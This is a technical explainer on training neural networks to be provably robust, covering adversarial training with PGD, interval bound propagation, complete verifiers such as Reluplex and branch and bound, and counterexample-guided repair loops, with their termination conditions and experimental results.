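# Robust training with a formal verifier in the loop

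## Adversarial training and what a verifier adds

Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network, called weights, until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, but it does little to constrain the network's answers on inputs close to those examples. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it when each pixel changes by an amount too small to notice. The changed photograph is an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies it.

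Robust training with a formal verifier in the loop is one remedy. It joins ordinary gradient training to a systematic search for inputs on which the network still fails, and the program that does the searching can also prove that no such input exists. That program is the verifier. (The word here means a prover of statements about a network, not a grader of a language model's answers.)

Any such method has to improve on adversarial training, whose standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first trained a small network normally on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by a single gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 6.4%. The 0.3 is the perturbation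 radius ε, the largest change allowed to any input value. On colour photographs, researchers usually use much smaller radii, such as 2/255 or 8/255.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the worst loss within the perturbation radius:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

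Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the network with its current weights, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Mądry and colleagues trace this form to Abraham Wald's statistics of the 1940s. It is attractive because it expresses a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough at some image, no allowed change to that image makes the network misclassify it, even a change found by an attack that nobody has invented yet.

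Danskin's theorem shows that one can train on such an objective by finding the input that maximises the loss, then taking an ordinary training step on that input. The theorem does not strictly apply to the usual kinds of network, because it assumes a smooth function and an exact maximiser, and neither is available. Mądry and colleagues used the step anyway and saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training.

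The inner maximum is the hard part to compute because the loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and climbing one doesn't rule out a higher one elsewhere. Every practical method therefore replaces the maximum with an estimate, and it matters a good deal whether that estimate is below or above the true value.

### An estimate from below

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual attack. It starts at a random point within the perturbation radius of the image. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves each pixel a small amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient component, and projects any pixel outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 and trained the network on the final point instead of the original image.

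Every point that PGD visits is a permitted input, so the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum, the worst loss over all permitted inputs. More steps or starting points can raise that bound. One adversarially trained network classified 93.2% of MNIST test images correctly against PGD with 40 steps from one starting point, and 91.8% against 100 steps. With 20 starting points, the same network's accuracy was 90.4% against 40 steps and 89.3% against 100.

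Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that robustness measured with PGD settles close to its true value. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows one case. An image of an eight was attacked with 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, at radius 0.1, and the network still classified it as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two. This example proves that PGD can miss a failure, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

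### A limit from above

The opposite approach passes the whole permitted set of inputs through the network at once, rather than individual inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is its simplest version. It sets lower and upper limits on each input value (the pixel minus ε and the pixel plus ε), then computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer.

For a linear layer with weight matrix W and offsets b, Gowal and colleagues write the limits as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. The new midpoint is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed, because in the worst case all the deviations push the same way. The usual non-linear unit, the ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both limits. The last layer gives an interval for the score of each class. Taking the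 lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class gives a set of scores at least as bad as any that a permitted input can produce. The loss at those scores is a certified upper bound on the inner maximum, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The intervals are an example of a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can reach and usually some that it cannot. The surplus arises because IBP treats the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently, when in fact they all depend on the same input. So the true worst loss lies between two numbers that a computer can actually obtain:

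loss at the PGD point ≤ worst loss within the radius ≤ loss from the certified bound

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training as minimising an upper bound. Reducing the lower bound doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss falls, whereas reducing the upper bound does once it drops below the loss's original value. However, the upper bound may start so high that it carries no information.

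### Specifications and counterexamples

A verifier checks a network against a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for every input in a given set. Robustness around one image is one example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write a specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For an image, the precondition is "within ε of this picture" and the postcondition is "the correct class has the highest score". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where a typical specification was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A counterexample is an input on which the network violates its specification, and an adversarial example is one kind of counterexample.

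Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) show in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a few layers added to a network can encode any specification that combines linear inequalities with "and" and "or". The enlarged network has a single output, which is positive when the original output satisfies the specification. For a classifier, this output is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the smallest margin over the input set is positive, the specification holds by at least that amount for every input in the set. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

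A verifier is sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the specification or returns a counterexample. IBP is sound but incomplete, because a negative lower bound on the margin may reflect either a real failure or loose intervals. PGD is a falsifier, a fast search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

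Both definitions have caveats. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Proofs also often assume an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, accept such idealisations provided the tool makes them explicit.

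### A network with two hidden units

An example small enough for pencil and paper shows most of what follows. Its hidden layer is the one that Katz and colleagues use to illustrate their own method. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the margin m has to stay positive:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

m = 1.5 − (h₁ + h₂)

For positive x only h₁ is active, and for negative x only h₂ is. Their sum is therefore the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The margin is smallest at either end of the range, where it is 0.5, so the network is safe.

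PGD moves to one end of the interval from any starting point except exactly zero, and finds a margin of 0.5. This is the true minimum, but PGD doesn't prove it. IBP bounds x and −x separately between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least −0.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove robustness. The margin can't actually reach −0.5, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

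With two classes and the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), PGD finds a loss of 0.47, which happens to be the true worst case, and IBP gives an upper bound of 0.97.

We can now split the input range at zero. On the half from 0 to 1, −x is never positive, so h₂ is 0. The sum is therefore at most 1, and IBP gives a margin of at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. The two halves cover every input, so IBP proves the network safe, which it could not do on the unsplit range.

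A tighter relaxation would have completed the proof without the split. Some verifiers bound each ReLU with a triangle instead of a box, so the upper bound on its output is a linear function of its input. For this network, the bounds are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and the margin is again at least 0.5. When a proof fails, a verifier can therefore split the problem into pieces or use more computation to get tighter bounds on the whole problem, and practical verifiers do both.

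### Three kinds of complete verifier

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. The constraints describe a counterexample to the specification, so if no values satisfy them, the specification holds. Reluplex gives every variable a provisional value, which may violate some constraints. It first repairs the linear constraints using the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Then it repairs a ReLU whose output does not match its input, which may break a linear constraint again. After a few failed repairs of the same ReLU (five in their experiments), it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive.

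On the toy network, the solver searches for an x with h₁ + h₂ of at least 1.5. The values x = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5 satisfy the linear constraints, but h₂ should be ReLU(−1) = 0, which lowers the sum to 1. No repair can succeed, so the solver splits on h₁. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ cannot exceed 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ cannot exceed 1. Neither case allows a sum of 1.5, so the specification holds.

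Each of the aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs, so listing every combination of active and inactive units would mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex checked far fewer and settled most of the specifications that Katz and colleagues tried. For one specification, it found a counterexample that confirmed a fault already suggested by simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network to remove the fault, which would complete one pass of the search and retraining loop by hand.

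Mixed-integer programming encodes the same choice as a number. For a ReLU with output h and an input z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the four inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). If a = 0, h must be 0, and if a = 1, h must equal z. An off-the-shelf optimiser can then minimise the margin exactly. If a may also take values between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle relaxation from the previous section.

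A ReLU needs such a variable only if its sign is in doubt, which is how Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with more than 100,000 units. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 were in doubt within radius 0.1 of a test image. The number in doubt depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained on a certified bound had 121 in doubt, while the one trained with PGD had 546 and took the verifier almost forty times as long.

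Branch and bound is organised around splitting. In Bunel and colleagues' version, the verifier keeps a list of subproblems, takes one and splits it. For each part, it computes a lower limit on the margin from a relaxation, and an upper limit by running the network on an actual input. If that input has a negative margin, it is a counterexample and the search can stop. A part whose lower limit is positive cannot contain a counterexample, so the verifier discards it. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the specification. The toy example needed one split and two discards. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of this scheme, with its own splitting rule and a loose relaxation, which on the toy network is no better than IBP's boxes.

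A verifier can split either the input range or the state of a ReLU. In the toy network, cutting the input at zero is equivalent to fixing the state of h₁. The two differ in an image classifier, where cutting each of several hundred pixel ranges just once produces far too many boxes to check. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only on ReLUs. Input splitting still works well for networks with few inputs, like the aircraft ones.

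The other choice is how to compute the limits. Early versions solved a linear program for every part. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) instead passes linear limits through the network on graphics processors while enforcing the splits already made. The method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs, and the verifier built on it won the field's 2021 competition.

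### Why the problem is NP-complete

All three methods end up dividing the problem into cases, and there is reason to doubt that anyone will find a way to avoid this, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear specifications. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly, when one exists, could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, including many for which decades of research have produced no fast method.

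Katz and colleagues argue from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, where each clause offers three alternatives. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for n clauses, so it can output n exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast.

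*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the published proof. One gap arose because the inputs are real numbers. Katz and colleagues added a small device to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the condition as they state it also allows 0.5. The repaired proof also shows that all the difficulty lies in choosing which side of zero each ReLU is on. Once those choices are fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve efficiently. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, but without a limit it stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

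Even approximate verification is hard in the worst case. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius. A particular network can be much easier to verify, as the 312 doubtful units out of 48,064 show. Still, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that hard instances often cannot be solved within a reasonable computing budget.

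In training, it matters little whether the verifier that found a counterexample has bugs, because anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it once. A proof that no counterexample exists is generally harder to check, and it is only as reliable as the program that produced it.

### Two measures of accuracy

Researchers report separate measures of robustness for attacks and proofs. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under the attacks tried. It can only overestimate robustness, since a better attack might find more failures. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that the network answers correctly everywhere within the perturbation radius. It can only underestimate robustness, because some inputs may be safe even though the verifier could not prove it.

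Tjeng and colleagues' results for an MNIST network at radius 0.4 show how much accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can differ. The network classified 73.9% of unaltered test images correctly, and 60.8% under PGD attack. The best earlier certified bound guaranteed only 37.5%. Their complete verifier, which gave a definite result for every image, showed that the true robust accuracy was 51.0%. PGD had therefore missed failures on 9.8% of the test images, and the earlier bound had failed to certify 13.5% that were robust.

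Attacks and proofs do not always agree this exactly. For a PGD-trained network at radius 0.1, the same verifier found counterexamples for 4.2% of the images and proofs for 92.8%, and it ran out of time on the remaining 3%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues, like most of the field, count an undecided image as a failure. Neither the attack results nor the proofs cover larger changes or images outside the test set.

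### Where a verifier can enter training

Adversarial training uses a search procedure for its inner maximum, and the obvious way to add a verifier is to have it do this search and supply failing inputs. If the constant in the toy network were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the margin at x = 1 would be −0.2, and a complete verifier would return that point or a similar one. Training would add the point to the data and adjust the weights, and the verifier would run again. This is the simplest form of counterexample-guided training, and whether it terminates is a separate question.

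A verifier can also supply a relaxation for training to search. IBP's intervals for the original toy network include the combination h₁ = h₂ = 1, which no input produces. Training can search for the worst point in this larger set and require a positive margin even there. This requirement is stricter than the specification, but a network that meets it is easier to verify.

The verifier can instead supply a bound for training to minimise, which removes the need to search for individual inputs. The toy margin can be written as c − a₁h₁ − a₂h₂, with a₁ and a₂ positive. IBP's lower limit on this margin is c − a₁ − a₂, which is an ordinary function of the weights, so gradient descent can raise it by minimising the corresponding loss. If c stays at 1.5 and a₁ and a₂ each fall from 1 to 0.7, the limit rises from −0.5 to 0.1. The network was already safe before the change, but IBP can now prove it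 without splitting.

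## The loop of searching, retraining and checking again

The simplest form of counterexample-guided training is a loop of four steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Run the verifier on the network. If it proves the specification, stop.
3. If it returns a counterexample instead, add that input to a stored list.
4. Train again, now also requiring the network to meet the specification at every input on the list, and return to step 2.

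Many papers call the loop "repair", because they start from a trained network with a known fault and try to keep the rest of its behaviour intact. The same steps can train a controller, whose inputs are the states of the system it controls.

Any network the loop returns satisfies its specification, however crude the training in step 4, because the last call to the verifier proved it. But the loop may never finish, because retraining may fail to remove a counterexample, the verifier may run out of time, or new counterexamples may keep appearing.

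Pulina and Tacchella (2010) describe an early version of the loop in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They verified an abstraction of the network, a simplified model whose safety guarantees the network's safety. A failure of the abstraction may be spurious, meaning that the real network behaves correctly on that input. Their program refined the abstraction after a spurious counterexample and tried again, and they also used these counterexamples to correct the network automatically. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, classify this correction as a way of adding inputs to the training set. They credit a 2020 paper by Goldberger and colleagues with the first algorithm close to the four steps above.

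### Ways to remove a counterexample

The simplest method is to add the counterexample to the training data with its correct label. But training minimises the average loss, which one input among tens of thousands hardly affects, so the network may still fail on the counterexample. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, fine-tuned image classifiers on small sets of adversarial examples. For comparison, they also tried simply adding the examples to the training data, and concluded that this needs larger sets to be effective.

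A specification also doesn't always give a label for a counterexample. One specification for the collision-avoidance networks covers encounters with a distant and much slower aircraft, and requires only that "clear of conflict" is not the least advised of the five options. In a counterexample, the network ranks that option last, but the specification doesn't determine what the five scores should have been.

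Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, avoid both problems by turning each counterexample into a constraint on training. They first express the specification as a margin, written m(θ, x) for weights θ and input x. Where the specification joins conditions with "and", the margin is the smallest of their individual margins, and where it joins them with "or", the largest. For the aircraft example, the margin is the highest score among the other four options minus the score of "clear of conflict", because these networks advise the option with the lowest score. (A margin of exactly zero counts as satisfying the specification here.) SpecRepair then trains on

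minimise over θ: training loss(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −m(θ, xᵢ))

where the xᵢ are the counterexamples. Each penalty is zero once the network meets the specification at xᵢ, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The penalty weights μᵢ start at 1. After each training run, SpecRepair doubles the weight of every counterexample that still violates the specification, then trains again from the current network. The ordinary training loss stays in the formula throughout, and this protects the network's accuracy.

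*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) replaces retraining with a verifier that computes the new weights. A verifier normally searches over inputs with the weights fixed, but here it searches over changes to the weights with the counterexample fixed. If every layer could change, the unknown changes would multiply one another and make the problem too hard, so the method changes only one layer. For a fixed input, the values entering that layer are constants, so the rest of the network can be treated as an ordinary network whose inputs are the weight changes. An existing verifier can then decide whether any change within a given limit corrects the output. Repeating the query with different limits, for example by binary search, finds the smallest change that works. Each additional counterexample adds another copy of the network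 to the query, so the computation required grows quickly. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later extended the approach to changes in several layers.

A small change in the weights can still be a large change in behaviour, as Goldberger and colleagues' own illustration shows. Their toy network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and two output scores:

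y₁ = h₁ − h₂

y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

On one input, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the scores y₁ and y₂ are −2 and 2, and the network predicts the second label. Suppose the first label is correct, so the repair must make y₁ at least y₂. The smallest such repair to the output layer changes the two weights on h₂ from −1 and 1 to 0, which makes both scores 0. The repaired network computes y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = −h₁. Since h₁ is the output of a ReLU and is never negative, the network can no longer score the second label above the first on any input.

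Goldberger and colleagues measured the same effect on a digit classifier with 97% accuracy. They had trained it to give odd labels to 100 secret inputs, called watermarks, which let a vendor recognise a stolen copy. They then computed the smallest change to the output layer that would alter the label of a single watermark. When they minimised the largest change to any one weight, accuracy fell to 87% on average. When they minimised the sum of all the changes, it averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. Changing the labels of five watermarks at once under the first measure lowered average accuracy to 59%. The computation does not use the training data, so it does not protect the network's other answers.

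Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared these approaches on 36 repair problems for the aircraft networks, with a limit of three hours each. In 28 cases, SpecRepair produced a network that the verifier could prove safe. Goldberger and colleagues' method timed out on all 36. A third tool, nRepair, which sends failing inputs to a modified copy of the network, succeeded in 29 cases. The training data for these networks are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the original network on randomly sampled inputs. The median agreement was 99.5% for SpecRepair and 87.6% for nRepair. DL2, which trains on logical constraints but doesn't check the result with a verifier, produced only three networks that later passed verification.

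One network repaired by SpecRepair did much worse than the median. It gave the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of the sampled inputs, although its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. Presumably the scores of several options are so close in this network that tiny shifts change their order. The verifier still proved the network safe, because the specification covers only distant, slow aircraft and one of the five options.

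SpecRepair also did well on image classifiers, where the specification was robustness within radius 0.03. It repaired all 100 MNIST cases, leaving a median accuracy of 96.0%, down from 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it repaired 88 of 100 cases, while DL2 repaired all 100 but took about six times as long. However, each of these specifications covers only the surroundings of a single image. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues asked for robustness around 25 MNIST images at once, SpecRepair succeeded in three of four attempts.

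### When the loop must end

Goldberger and colleagues also ran their method inside the full loop, on one aircraft network with a known fault. The first two repairs each changed a single weight, and the third changed two. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still trying to verify the network after the third repair. The counterexamples it had found were far apart, which suggests that the fault was not confined to a small region. The run failed because one call to the verifier took too long, so we can't tell from it whether the loop would have ended if every call had been fast.

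Boetius and colleagues study that question by assuming that both steps always succeed. They treat the loop as a method for robust optimisation, which means optimising under a constraint that must hold for every value of some unknown quantity. Here the unknown quantity is the input:

minimise over θ: J(θ), subject to m(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

X is the set of inputs that the specification covers, and J measures how good the weights are in other respects, for example by the training loss or the distance from the original weights. Each input in X has its own constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints. Step 4 solves the same problem with constraints only for the stored inputs. Step 2 searches X for the input with the smallest margin.

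If the loop ends, its answer is optimal for the full problem. Removing constraints can never make the best achievable J worse, so weights that are best under the stored constraints, and turn out to satisfy all the others, are also best under all of them. (Gradient training usually finds only a local optimum, and the result then holds in that weaker sense.)

For linear models the loop always ends, provided the verifier returns the worst counterexample and X is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A linear function over such a shape takes its smallest value at a corner, so every counterexample can be taken to be a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one that is already on the list. Retraining has made the margin there non-negative, and no other input has a smaller margin, so the specification holds everywhere. The same argument covers a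 single ReLU or sigmoid neuron over a box. Its output only rises or only falls as any one input value increases, so one can move from any worst input to a corner without raising the margin. However, a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to give a useful limit on the number of rounds.

With few inputs, the argument makes the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 linear models from a database index, each of which predicts the position of a number in a sorted list and must not be wrong by more than 100 places. Each condition in the specification covers an interval, which has two corners. They wrote down the constraints for all the corners and gave the whole problem to a standard solver, which finds the best solution whenever one exists. It succeeded for 72% of the models, so the other 28% could not meet the specification with any weights. On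 the same models, SpecRepair succeeded for 58%, and Ouroboros, a tool that adds counterexamples to the data and refits, for 30%. (Boetius and colleagues allowed SpecRepair at most two rounds and Ouroboros at most five.)

The corner argument fails for networks with hidden layers. If the margin of the two-unit toy network from the previous section were h₁ + h₂ − 0.1, which equals |x| − 0.1, its smallest value would be at x = 0, in the middle of the range. Retraining can also move the worst input to where the verifier has never found one.

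If X is unbounded, the loop can run forever even with a perfect verifier. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network that has a single weight θ and must satisfy

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

while training minimises ReLU(−θ). Suppose training starts at θ = 1. At x = 1 both terms are zero, so the verifier can return that input. Retraining can satisfy the constraint at no cost by raising θ to 2, but then x = 2 is a counterexample. Raising θ to 3 makes x = 3 a counterexample, and so on. The solution is θ = −1, where the second term alone is enough for every x, but it has a cost of 1. Training always prefers the free fix, so each round moves θ further from the solution.

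Real specifications usually have bounded input sets, so counterexamples cannot diverge to infinity in this way. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop always ends for networks on bounded sets.

### A loop that stalls halfway

The termination proofs assume an optimal verifier, which returns the input with the smallest margin. Most available verifiers are early-exit verifiers, which stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues show that the choice between the two can determine whether the loop ends, even for a model with one weight and a bounded input set.

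The model computes θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative. Training minimises |θ|, so it returns the smallest θ that satisfies the stored constraints. The solution is θ = 1.

Before any counterexamples are stored, training sets θ to 0, so every x above 0 is a counterexample. Suppose the early-exit verifier returns 1/6. Retraining raises θ to 1/6, just enough to remove this counterexample. The verifier can then return 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3 in the next three rounds, following the formula 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each value is larger than the current θ, so it is a counterexample, and each retraining removes it. The loop runs forever, and θ approaches 1/2, which doesn't satisfy the specification.

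An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round because the output is most negative there. Retraining sets θ to 1. The verifier then finds that the smallest output is 0, so the loop stops after one repair.

This example requires a very unlikely sequence of counterexamples from the early-exit verifier, with ever smaller improvements and no input above 1/2. The example also assumes that retraining corrects each counterexample by the smallest possible amount. Suppose instead that retraining has to leave a margin of at least δ at every stored input. Then θ must exceed each stored x by at least δ, and because every new counterexample is larger than the current θ, each round raises θ by more than δ. With δ = 0.01, the loop needs at most 100 repairs, whatever counterexamples the verifier returns. However, the final θ may be as high as 1.01.

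A similar argument works for networks. Zhao and Kronqvist assume a fixed limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, which is reasonable if its weights are bounded. A network that is right by a margin of δ at one input is then right everywhere in a small ball around it. Finitely many such balls can cover a bounded input set. Zhao and Kronqvist conclude that if their fine-tuning problem has a solution, some finite set of adversarial examples is enough to make the network robust around every training image it classifies correctly.

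Their theorem shows that such a set exists, not that the loop will find it, but the balls also limit how long the loop can run. If the same rate limit holds for every network the loop produces, and retraining always achieves the margin, every new counterexample must lie outside the balls around all the stored ones. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that are at least a fixed distance apart, so the loop must end with either kind of verifier. This argument doesn't settle the question that Boetius and colleagues left open, which allows unlimited weights and requires no margin. It also gives no useful estimate of the number of rounds, because the number of balls that fit grows exponentially with the number of input values.

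### Why old counterexamples must stay on the list

All of these arguments rely on step 3. If training uses only the latest counterexample, the loop can run forever, even for a linear model with an optimal verifier. In one example, the margin is b + ax − 1 for x between −1 and 1, and training minimises a² + b². The solution is a = 0 and b = 1, which makes the margin zero everywhere.

Training starts with a = b = 0, where the margin is −1 at every input, and the verifier returns, say, x = 1. The solution with the smallest norm that fixes this is a = b = 1/2. It raises the margin at x = 1 to zero, but the margin at x = −1 is still −1, so the verifier returns that input. If training now drops the old constraint, the solution with the smallest norm is a = −1/2 and b = 1/2, and the margin at x = 1 is −1 again. The two counterexamples then alternate forever. If training instead keeps both constraints,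 it finds a = 0 and b = 1 in the second round, and the verifier proves the specification.

Standard adversarial training keeps no such list. At each step it attacks the current network and discards the previous perturbations. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that this was not enough for the unusually demanding task of training networks to test verifiers. Each network needed a few planted counterexamples that attacks would not find, so training had to make it fail at the planted inputs and withstand PGD everywhere else nearby. Convergence was difficult because training on a new perturbation often made the network fail on others, including those from earlier passes through the data.

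Their remedy was a sliding window. For each example, the program stores the perturbations PGD found in the most recent passes and trains on the average loss over all of them. Zhou and colleagues tested windows of different lengths on four combinations of input size and perturbation radius, with ten planted counterexamples per network and five training runs for each setting. With a window of one pass, which is equivalent to standard adversarial training, no planted counterexamples ended up hidden from attack in any run. A window of ten passes did no better. With 100 passes, an average of 3.6 to 8.0 of the ten were hidden, depending on the setting, and with 300 passes the average was 5.8 to 10.

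The conflict between the two goals probably makes forgetting much worse here than in ordinary robust training, where the network doesn't have to fail anywhere. The networks were also small, with inputs of 25 or 75 numbers. But the need for a window of more than ten passes shows that a network can lose a correction long after learning it. A window limits memory use by capping the number of stored perturbations, but it loses the guarantee that a complete list provides.

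### The worst counterexample or the first one

In theory an optimal verifier is better, but it has to keep searching after it finds a counterexample. To test whether the advantage outweighs the extra searching, Boetius and colleagues modified the ERAN verifier so that it could either run as an optimal verifier or stop at the first counterexample. They retrained networks with SpecRepair's penalty method.

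Their main tests were on 50 MNIST repairs and 34 aircraft repairs. Each MNIST repair had to make a small network robust within radius 0.03 around 25 training images at once. The aircraft repairs concerned the specification about distant, slow aircraft, which 34 of the 45 networks violate. Each repair had a limit of three hours. The percentages come from Boetius and colleagues' slides on the work, which count two running times as equal if they differ by at most 30 seconds:

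| | MNIST | Aircraft networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal verifier needed fewer rounds | 56% | 79% |
| Early-exit verifier needed fewer rounds | 20% | 18% |
| Optimal verifier took less time | 6% | 0% |
| Early-exit verifier took less time | 86% | 97% |

Using the worst counterexample usually saves rounds, as the theory suggests, but finding it takes longer than the rounds it saves. The early-exit verifier also completed repairs in all 84 cases, while the optimal verifier ran out of time on six aircraft networks and succeeded in 96% of the MNIST cases. Accuracy after repair was almost the same with both.

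The choice made little difference to the running time on two sets of smaller networks. The two verifiers finished within 30 seconds of each other in 74% of cases for the networks that predict whether two particles will collide, and in 92% for the networks from the database index.

None of these experiments showed signs of an endless loop. When a repair failed, either time ran out or retraining could not remove a counterexample, and the number of rounds was never unusually high. This may be because the implementation required a small positive margin of 0.0001 at each counterexample, which rules out the kind of stalling in the one-weight example. More likely, ordinary verifiers don't return counterexamples in such an unhelpful order. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only small networks and short specifications. Boetius and colleagues say that robustness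 around 25 images has no practical relevance, and that they chose this size so they could run many repairs.

### Running a falsifier first

Only the last round of the loop needs a proof. In every earlier round the verifier only has to find a counterexample, and a falsifier may do that faster. SpecRepair's falsifier is a general-purpose global optimiser that searches for the input with the smallest margin. SpecRepair calls the verifier only when this search finds no violation, and the loop continues if the verifier finds a counterexample that the optimiser missed. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that the verifier typically runs only once. They also found that letting the optimiser continue to the worst violation led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first. This is consistent with the later results with ERAN, because a longer search takes much less computation in a falsifier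 than in a complete verifier.

Boetius and colleagues tried PGD, with ten random starting points, as the falsifier on the MNIST repairs. It found counterexamples about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier, and some were worse violations, so it could also reduce the number of training rounds, as an optimal verifier does. Repair as a whole sped up less consistently. Starting with PGD was fastest in 70% of cases, but the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. After PGD stopped finding failures, the verifier often found more, and each of these required another round of training and another slow search.

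The best falsifier depends on the network. The running time of SpecRepair's global optimiser grows exponentially with the number of input values. On MNIST, the optimiser was no faster than the early-exit verifier and tended to find milder violations. On the aircraft networks, which have five input values, it was about ten times faster than the verifier, but using it sometimes increased the number of rounds or produced a final network that took longer to verify. PGD generally found no counterexamples on the aircraft networks, although all 34 violated the specification.

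## What exact search finds that gradient attacks miss

PGD is a poor substitute for a verifier on the aircraft networks, but it does much better on image classifiers, where researchers mostly use adversarial training. If PGD almost always finds the worst input there, a verifier would supply nearly the same training examples but need far more computation.

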